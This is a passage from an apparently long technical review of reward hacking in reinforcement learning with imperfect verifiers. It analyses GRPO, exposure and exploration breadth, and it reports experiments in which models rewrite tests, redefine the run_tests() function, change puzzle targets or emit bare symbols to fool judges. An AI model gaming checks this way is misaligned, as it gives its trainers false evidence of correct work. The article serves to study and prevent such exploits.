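# Exploration Breadth and Reward Hacking under Imperfect Verification in Reinforcement Learning

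## Rollouts, verifiers and what it means to explore widely

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the system the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses or actions in a given situation. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. When the policy is a language model, the scorer is usually called the verifier and is often a program or a second model. A verifier might run code against tests, compare a final answer with an answer key, or grade an essay by a rubric.

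Learning of this kind depends on exploration, because a policy can only be pushed towards behaviour that it has sampled at least once. Sampling widely turns up better solutions, but it also turns up the verifier's mistakes. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises while the thing the designer wanted gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

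### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The verifier runs three tests: [1, 4, 9] should give 9, [2, 3] should give 3, and [5] should give 5. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise. A program that compares every element passes. A program that returns the last element also passes, because each test list ends with its largest number, but it would return 1 instead of 9 for [9, 1].

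Real test suites can be about this thin. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has an average of 3.1 tests per task, compared with 105.4 in an automatically extended version.

Much current work trains on such rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step, the current policy generates a group of programs, say eight, for the same prompt, and the verifier scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they spread around their mean.

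advantage of a rollout = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above its group's average, so the update raises the probability of every token in it. If the advantage is negative, the update lowers those probabilities. GRPO clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability to keep one step from moving the policy too far. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), for example, sets the clipping bounds at 0.8 and 1.28. Many versions also penalise drift from a reference policy, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

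If one program in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the passing program gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or 2.47, and each failing one gets −0.35. Lyu and colleagues give the general formula for a rewarded rollout's advantage in a group of eight as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of rollouts that earn the reward.

| Rewarded rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each unrewarded rollout |
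|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

The exact figures depend on a convention. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation by dividing by the group size rather than by one less, which turns 2.47 into 2.65. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, group size and the diversity of rewards matter too. A lone reward in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, and in a group of 64 it gets 7.88. (The training objective averages over the group, so that larger number also counts for a smaller fraction of the update.)

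This arithmetic uses only whether each program passes, not whether it is correct. If the only passing program is one that returns the last element, it gets +2.47, and the step penalises all seven failures, including any that were nearly right. If a correct program and the last-element program both pass, each gets +1.62, so the step does not favour the correct one.

When Zhang trained three small models on MBPP with groups of eight programs, some updates had only wrong programs to reinforce. Zhang rechecked the passing programs against the extended tests, and in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed. Not every program that failed was wrong. For one model, an audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the recheck confirmed 47.57% as wrong code and attributed much of the rest to faulty tests, mismatched conventions and resource limits.

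When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal, whether all eight passed or all eight failed. Some training recipes discard such groups. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) instead starts with four programs per problem and, if their rewards are equal, samples more until they differ or the group reaches eight. This slightly increases exploration on problems where the policy is stuck. It also creates a few more chances to sample a wrong program that the verifier accepts on problems where no correct program is competing with it.

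### Two rewards and two kinds of error

In this example, the proxy reward is the verifier's output, which is 1 if the function passes three tests. The true reward reflects what the designer wanted, so it is 1 if the function returns the largest number in any list. Training uses only the proxy reward.

A verifier departs from the true reward when it rewards a wrong response (a false positive) or rejects a correct one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the probability of a reward given that the response is wrong, and the false negative rate as the probability of no reward given that the response is correct. A wrong response that the verifier rewards is an accepted error. An exploit is a kind of behaviour that repeatably produces accepted errors, as returning the last element does here.

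Verifiers differ in the errors they tend to make. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the survey reports a rule-based answer checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. String matching can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Test suites can make both kinds of error, since a suite that checks too little passes incorrect programs and a wrong test rejects correct ones. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that deliberately mixing either kind of faulty problem into code training did harm.

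Developers already consider false positives when choosing verifiers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) scored mathematics by rules and competition code by predefined test cases. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Fixed tests avoid that problem, but they can still accept incorrect programs, such as the last-element program.

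What counts as a verifier error also depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi note that if the goal is valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The designer therefore has to choose what the "true reward" is before anyone can measure a verifier against it.

### Reward hacking as a disagreement about order

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Take two reward functions and a set of policies, and write J₁ and J₂ for the average total reward that a policy earns under each. The pair is hackable on that set if it contains two policies, π and π′, such that

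J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the coding task, suppose policy A writes a correct program half the time and a failing one otherwise, while policy B writes a correct program 30% of the time, the last-element program 60% of the time and a failing one 10% of the time. B has the higher average proxy reward, 0.9 to 0.5, but A has the higher average true reward, 0.5 to 0.3. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to language models in the same way, with verifier reward as the proxy and correctness as the true return. They observe that the training objective depends only on the total share of responses the verifier accepts, not on how many of those are correct.

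A proxy can sometimes be simpler than the true reward without ever contradicting it. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which is worth more to the owner.

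The safe case, though, assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, the owner values cleaning only the kitchen at 1 and cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, at 0.5. The proxy rewards are 0 and 0.5, which reverses the owner's ranking.

This is an instance of a general theorem. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial and not equivalent are hackable. An open set here is, roughly, one where any policy's action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction without leaving the set. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each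 combination of state and action, so each reward function has one constant direction of steepest increase as those frequencies vary. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent hackability, because they still contain an open set.

Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the visit patterns must not all lie on a single line. On a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal, so no non-trivial partner can be both different and unhackable. The corrected result applies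 to the cleaning robot with its eight fixed choices of rooms.

It is unclear how far these theorems apply to language models, because they cover environments with finitely many states and actions. A network's possible policies form a continuum, so the exception for finite policy sets doesn't apply directly. But a network also has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so its policies need not contain an open subset of the space of all policies. The theorems aren't needed for the coding task, because policies A and B already show that its proxy is hackable. It is harder to tell whether training ever moves from a policy like A to one like B. Skalse and colleagues say explicitly that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking, and they propose that future work weight each bad pair of policies by the probability that optimisation encounters it. Exploration breadth is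 relevant because it can affect that probability.

Unlike Skalse, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy ends with a lower true reward than a chosen base policy. Suppose true accuracy starts at 20%, climbs to 50%, and falls back to 40% while the proxy keeps rising. The fall from 50% to 40% is an inverted pair in Skalse's sense, but it does not count as hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition if the baseline is 20%, because the final policy is still more accurate. The looser usage, in which hacking means that the proxy rises while true reward falls, follows Skalse and applies before true reward drops below the baseline.

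### Three things called breadth

"Exploring more widely" can mean drawing more rollouts, drawing more varied ones, or drawing from a distribution that reaches the responses that matter. One often happens without the others, so a claim about "more exploration" is hard to assess without knowing which is meant.

The number of rollouts is the easiest aspect of exploration breadth to control. If a policy produces a given kind of response with probability s, then n independent rollouts include at least one such response with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a response that occurs once in a hundred attempts, this probability is about 8% with 8 rollouts, 15% with the 16 per question used in DeepSeek-R1, and 47% with the 64 used in DeepSeekMath. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use the formula for rare correct answers and note that anything much rarer than one in n will seldom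 appear. The formula applies equally to rare wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Spread describes how evenly the policy distributes probability across responses. Researchers usually measure it with entropy, which is zero when one response is certain and grows as probability spreads over more responses. They usually adjust it with temperature, which flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. Some methods instead add a diversity bonus, an extra reward for rollouts that differ from the rest of their group.

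Coverage describes where a model places its probability. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) formalises it with a coverage profile, which compares the model with a reference distribution that contains good responses. *TailSFT* (2026) explains the profile at scale N as the share of the reference distribution's probability that falls on responses the model underweights by a factor of N or more, so a smaller value is better. If a tenth of the reference programs use a technique that the model produces a thousand times less often than the reference does, the profile at N = 100 is at least 0.1, and a hundred samples will mostly miss that technique. *The Coverage Principle* proves that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws N responses and keeps the best.

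Spread and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose the coding model gives the correct program a probability of 0.6 and each of 400 other programs 0.001, and one of those 400 is the last-element exploit. For simplicity, treat each program as a single choice. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the entropy, but the correct program's probability falls from 60% to about 6%, and the exploit's rises from 0.1% to 0.24%. If the exploit had started at 0.6 and the correct program at 0.001, the same change would have made the exploit less likely and the correct program more likely. Raising the temperature shifts probability from likely programs to unlikely ones, so its effect on hacking depends on which of the two was rare to begin with.

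Similar divergences appear in trained models. Wu and colleagues compared which questions models could solve at least once in many attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. On a leg-counting puzzle, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28% of questions in one attempt, while the model it started from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. Across all the benchmarks, a later version of the trained model failed on 175 questions that the starting model could solve, and solved 48 that the starting model could not. This loss occurred even though the training recipe included several measures meant to sustain exploration. In some models, average uncertainty about each next token rose while the variety of final answers fell, so "entropy" can refer to at least two quantities that sometimes move in opposite directions.

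Coverage also changes during training. *The Coverage Principle* shows it getting worse during pre-training while the model's KL divergence from its data steadily falls. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains how changing coverage affects reinforcement learning. Picking the best of many samples always uses the same base model, so that model's coverage determines how many samples are enough. In reinforcement learning, the samples come from the policy being trained, and each update changes which responses it is likely to produce next.

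Coverage also depends on which outputs are counted. A policy can cover correct programs well and exploits badly, or the reverse, and most measurements in this literature track only correct programs.

### The argument that wider sampling increases hacking

The concern about exploration is that wider sampling increases hacking. Imperfect verifiers reward some wrong responses, wider sampling reaches more of those responses, and training reinforces whatever the verifier rewards. Gupta and Joshi make this last point about GRPO in particular, which they say amplifies false positives along with everything else the verifier accepts.

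Each premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because wider sampling also reaches more correct responses, which compete for the same reward. Suppose a policy writes a correct program 10% of the time and an accepted error 1% of the time. Moving from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance that a group contains an accepted error from about 8% to 47%. But the chance that accepted errors are the *only* rewarded programs in the group, so that all the positive advantage goes to wrong code, falls from 3.7% to 0.06%. Which of these probabilities matters depends on how fast exploits become more common once training has begun to reinforce them, and a formula for a single step can't determine that.

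| Step in the argument | What it leaves open | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier rewards some wrong responses | Which errors a policy can learn to repeat, and what it costs to remove them | Which verifier errors training amplifies; Better verification and where to spend it |
| Wider sampling reaches more of them | How exposure, the rate at which a policy produces exploits that the verifier accepts, varies between flaws; whether staying near a trusted policy keeps them out of reach | How sampling finds a flaw in the verifier; Keeping the policy close to a trusted one |
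| Training reinforces what the verifier rewards | Why some accepted errors spread and others don't; what happens when a faulty score selects responses with no training at all | Which verifier errors training amplifies; Picking the best of many samples with a faulty score |
| Therefore wider sampling increases hacking | Whether the extra correct solutions outcompete the extra errors | When wider exploration prevents hacking |
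| The same reasoning applies when a learned model replaces the real environment | Whether wider data collection repairs model exploitation, in which a policy scores well because the model is wrong | How policies exploit a learned world model; Which rollouts to collect when training a world model |

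## How sampling finds a flaw in the verifier

If a single rollout has probability p of containing an exploit, a group of G rollouts has probability 1 − (1 − p)^G of containing at least one. For an exploit that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts, this probability is 0.8% in a group of 8, 6% in a group of 64 and 40% in a group of 512.

One group is a small part of a training run. Lyu and colleagues trained on 32 prompts per step with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts per step and 76,800 over 300 steps. An exploit with p = 0.001 would have a 23% chance of appearing in the first step and would appear about 77 times over the run even if training never made it more likely, so a policy will almost certainly sample it at some point. Sampling it once changes little, because one update moves the probabilities only slightly. In the runs where a policy adopted an exploit, the verifier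 had rewarded that behaviour between 234 and 804 times beforehand. How quickly these rewards accumulate is a better guide to risk than the chance that the exploit appears at all.

### Exposure

Exposure measures that speed. For a given kind of wrong response, it is the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = rollouts per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Propensity is how often the starting policy produces the behaviour, and the acceptance rate is the verifier's false positive rate on that behaviour. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers merely assert that they are correct, and a judge accepts half of these. A step of 256 rollouts then yields 2.56 rewarded assertions on average.

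Developers often test a judge by giving it a list of nonsense answers and counting how many it accepts. This doesn't show whether the policy ever produces such answers, and a flaw it never triggers earns no reward. Studying the policy alone is also insufficient, because its habits earn no reward if the judge always rejects them.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

To test whether exposure predicts hacking, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with integer answers. A language-model judge compared each answer with the reference and supplied the entire reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether the answer was correct. They used seven judges and measured the accuracy of six, which ranged from 93% to 99% on the policy's ordinary answers.

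They tracked 14 patterns of answer that contained no real mathematical work, such as a lone punctuation mark or an unsupported claim to be right. They tested each judge on one example of each pattern across 471 problems. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while another accepted a single symbol on 84.7% of them and rarely accepted anything else.

The policy rarely produced any of these patterns by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of the answers with the patterns. They made three versions of the dataset, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A pattern's frequency therefore didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it. The researchers then sampled each fine-tuned policy 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure the propensities,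 and recorded their exposure scores before training began.

The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, hard and easy problems, and three random seeds. Nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

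Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's frequency and its acceptance rate. The pattern exploited first had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and the highest frequency in two, and in five runs it had neither.

Exposure has a smaller advantage when the task is to separate the patterns a policy exploits from those it doesn't. On the 24 core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The corresponding figure was 93.7% for acceptance rate alone, 84.7% for propensity alone, and 37.9% for the judge's overall accuracy, which is worse than chance. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its hard-problem runs, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.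 The more accurate judge accepted a particular symbol on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one on 13%.

Planting 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which made the dataset far from ordinary. Six further runs each planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

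| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| 2 | C | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| 2 | D | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| 3 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| 3 | E | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

Pattern B appears twice, with the same judge and the same acceptance rate. It lost when the policy produced it 0.59% of the time, and won when the policy produced it 1.40% of the time and its rival was weaker.

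Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the onset step was roughly proportional to one over exposure (the fitted slope on logarithmic scales was −1.03). The fitted curve puts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and at about half that for an exposure of 4, as one would expect if an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run. These predictions cover only the first exploit, because in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later grew faster and replaced it.

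In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that blocked the winning pattern. This delayed the first exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because another pattern took its place.

### Why hard prompts were the dangerous ones

This exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat.

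GRPO's group-relative advantage accounts for much of the difference. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, so a rewarded response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

A pattern also receives negative advantages whenever the judge rejects it, so it gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues write this as

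propensity × (a − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)),

where a is the pattern's acceptance rate and q₀ is the judge's acceptance rate over all the starting policy's answers. Take a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time. If the judge accepts 20% of answers overall, the factor after propensity is 1.0, and training favours the pattern strongly. If the judge accepts 65% overall, the factor is about −0.1, and training slightly discourages it. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mostly because it correctly gave low ranks to frequent patterns on easy problems. The hard and easy sets did come partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

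Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found a different relationship between difficulty and reward hacking. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to follow writing instructions and added a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy in full, the word appeared in half of all responses by step 38. This took 47 or 51 steps when the model satisfied the instructions from the start, and 58 or 77 when it could improve gradually. Very easy tasks were therefore riskier than moderate ones. The results probably differ from those of the mathematics experiment because of the form of the reward. Prime Intellect added the hidden bonus to the task score, so a response that already met every instruction could still earn more by including "silver". In the mathematics experiment, a correct answer already earned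 the full reward, so an exploit could add nothing.

### Where the first examples come from

None of the mathematics runs showed exploitation without planting. The three controls showed none over 300 steps, and neither did a run that trained the original policy against one of the most exploitable judges. That run produced five responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800. Before any fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 patterns. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03. The experiment is therefore good evidence, for one small model with known patterns, about which of several existing habits a policy will exploit. It gives no example of a policy acquiring such a habit on its own.

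However, ordinary training pipelines can introduce exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model works on two files, one with the puzzle and its solution and the other with the test. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

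To prepare models for reinforcement learning, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the test, but this doesn't filter out successful hacks because they pass too. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples were hacks.

Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and the other six improved at the puzzle itself. After fine-tuning, several of those six began hacking within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%. Llama3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero on the same data, so the examples alone didn't determine the outcome.

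In a separate test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks. Hacking began later with a share of 5% than with 10% or 20%. They also removed the hacks from the original data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any condition they tried.

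The fine-tuning examples affected the form of the exploit as well as its frequency. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data included hacks, almost always rewrote the test. A smaller model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach, and never rewrote the test.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an attempt to produce hacking without such a head start. The open research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, a vulnerable verifier for each type, and hints in the problem descriptions. It tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacking came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

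The slow learning that EleutherAI saw with Qwen probably wasn't mainly due to a lack of ability. The group next fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly able to find exploits, but Qwen was much less inclined to use them, which fits the earlier slow learning.

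### How rare is safe

A model is unlikely to learn an exploit so rare that it probably won't appear in the entire training run. Later work by EleutherAI found that it is difficult to establish whether a particular exploit is that rare. To estimate tiny exploit rates without drawing millions of samples, the group used importance sampling. It began the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, measured how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening by itself.

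At early checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first, the method gave a rate of three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in ten thousand. Much of the error came from the way early exploits arose. Of 56 exploits examined at one early checkpoint, 62.5% followed reasoning with no exploit-related words, so an opening about cheating did not capture how most of them arose. By a later checkpoint, only 16.7% lacked such words. The model in these experiments learned from supervised examples of exploits, so it is still unknown whether exploits in reinforcement learning also begin as accidents.

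In another set of runs, Prime Intellect measured how long rare behaviour takes to spread when it is always rewarded. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded the use of one particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
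| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. The company concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rare hacks just take longer to emerge. That is true in principle of any behaviour with a nonzero probability, but whether a rare hack matters in practice depends on the length of the run. With 128 rollouts per step, the model would have used "Tuesday" about once every five steps at the start, which is roughly 15 times as often as all 14 mathematics patterns combined before planting. Hacks as rare as those patterns can easily take longer to emerge than any training run lasts.

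Propensity can also rise before an exploit has earned much reward of its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge grade responses by a rubric and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two datasets. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, with onset between steps 68 and 478. (They placed onset where both the gap between biased and clean scores and the feature's share of high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.)

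The features that took hold early tended to appear already in good responses. In the setting with onset at step 68, the odds of seeing the feature in the first 60 steps were about equal in successful and unsuccessful responses. In the setting with onset at step 478, they were about half as high in successful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality raises the frequency of any feature that accompanies quality, so the policy reaches the bonus sooner, though their evidence is a correlation across six quite different runs. They attribute the absence of hacking in two settings to the rarity of the feature.

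### More rollouts per prompt

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, varied breadth directly. They recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts and two sizes of Qwen3 model. In most runs, the prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but didn't show it. A model could therefore define its own version and earn full reward for a wrong program. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

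With 16 prompts per step, the researchers compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt. Hacking began earlier with more rollouts, which they attribute to the greater chance of sampling a hack while hacks are still rare. They plot the onsets but don't tabulate them, and claim only that more rollouts "can" accelerate hacking. Onset also varied a good deal between repeated runs of the same recipe. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others by an average of 40% with 32 rollouts per prompt and 22% with 64.

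The comparison changes the total amount of sampling as well as the size of the groups. At the same learning rate, each step contained 256 rollouts in runs with 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,024 in runs with 64, so the runs with larger groups had made four times as many attempts by any given step. The result shows what happens when a developer uses more computation on each step, but not whether large groups are riskier than small ones for the same computation.

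Deng and colleagues also found that the starting policy's hacking rate poorly predicted the onset of hacking. Some policies with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach onset. This need not contradict the results on exposure, which came from different comparisons. The mathematics experiment ranked patterns competing within one run, and the forest experiment changed only the rewarded word. Different starting policies can also differ in how often they solve the problems correctly and in how quickly an update changes them. Propensity can therefore predict well which exploit a given policy will take up first, even when it poorly predicts which of two policies will hack sooner.

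Prompt order had a large effect. Training on easy problems first led to earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. This may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, and their correct solutions are too scarce to compete much with discovered hacks. This explanation is consistent with the mathematics runs, where exploitation was concentrated on hard problems.

To search for better orders, the researchers built a simulator that stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and any other outcome for each prompt. At each step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled prompts and then adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, using effects learned from real runs. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset of eight unseen recipes for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. They then used it to choose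 four hand-designed orders. In real training, these reached onset 96.6% later on average than four standard orders, and the share of correct solutions without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Since the prompts and the number of rollouts were the same, the number of rollouts is only one of several influences on when hacking begins.

### Counting successful groups

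When the total number of attempts is fixed, larger groups can make a rare behaviour harder to learn. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, where they trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a different tool, such as a hammer. The researchers made early switching to another tool rare in the training games, then tested whether reinforcement learning would teach it.

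Every run had 102,400 attempts. In the setting where switching was least rare, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 and 16 each, compared with three of ten with groups of 64 and one of ten with groups of 256. Most runs learned to switch for either all nine puzzle rules or none.

The model learns the new action from a group only if at least one attempt in the group uses that action and wins. A second win adds little because the group already reinforces the action. The researchers therefore calculated the expected number of successful groups in each run. A group of G attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one attempt uses the new action and wins. They added up this probability over all groups in the run, using the starting model's p from before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the action was 10% with about 10 expected successful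 groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

The same count reconciles this result with the earlier onset in the programming runs, where the number of groups per step stayed at 16 while each group grew. If the policy tries a hack in 1% of rollouts and the hack always earns the reward, an average of 2.4 of the 16 groups contain a success when each group has 16 rollouts, and 7.6 do when each has 64. In the puzzle runs, larger groups meant fewer groups, since 102,400 attempts make 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. If a behaviour succeeds in 1% of attempts, about 1,009 of the groups of 4 contain a success, compared with about 370 of the groups of 256.

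Both totals are far above 35, so this difference alone wouldn't explain why the large groups failed. The distribution of successes across problems also matters, as three hypothetical cases show.

| How often rollouts succeed with the behaviour | Successful groups with groups of 4 | Successful groups with groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1,009 | 370 |
| 20% on one prompt in twenty, never on the others | 756 | 20 |
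| 0.01% on every prompt | 10 | 10 |

The first two cases have the same average propensity. In the second, groups of 256 reach only about 20 prompts on which the behaviour can succeed, and further attempts on those prompts add no successful groups. The puzzles resembled this case, because the lock had changed in only about one problem in twenty. In the third case, successes are so rare that two almost never fall in the same group, so group size makes practically no difference.

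Applying the count to exploits is an inference, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied a useful action, in models of at most 85 million parameters. They say the threshold of 35 is specific to their puzzles and training recipe. A lower learning rate raised the number of successful groups needed two- to threefold, and dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, raised that number by about half. The basic mechanism should still apply to exploits, because the update depends only on rewards. However, an exploit also has to compete with the extra correct answers that larger groups find.

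The mathematics experiment can't settle whether the number of rewarded exploits or the number of successful groups better tracks hacking. It used only groups of eight, and when about 1% of rollouts are rewarded exploits, nearly every successful group of that size contains exactly one. The two counts diverge only when groups are large or an exploit is concentrated on a few prompts. Test suites with isolated faults could easily produce concentrated exploits, since a missing test affects only one problem. For such exploits, counting successful groups implies that spreading a fixed budget over more prompts creates more opportunities to learn the exploit than drawing more rollouts on each prompt.

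Repetition also creates opportunities. In the puzzle experiments, showing the same 400 problems eight times, still in groups of 256, raised the number of runs that learned to switch from one of ten to all ten. When the action was so rare that no run had learned it, increasing the budget four- or eightfold led 15 of 20 runs to learn it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. If exploits behave in the same way, the absence of hacking in a short pilot run is weak evidence that a run eight times as long will also be free of it.

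## Which verifier errors training amplifies

A wrong program spreads during training only if the verifier keeps rewarding it. Suppose a verifier misjudges one program in ten at random. A wrong program that earns a reward by luck will probably earn nothing the next time. Over many rollouts, all wrong programs earn about the same small average reward, so training doesn't favour any one of them. But a test suite with a missing test accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it, so training can reinforce that program.

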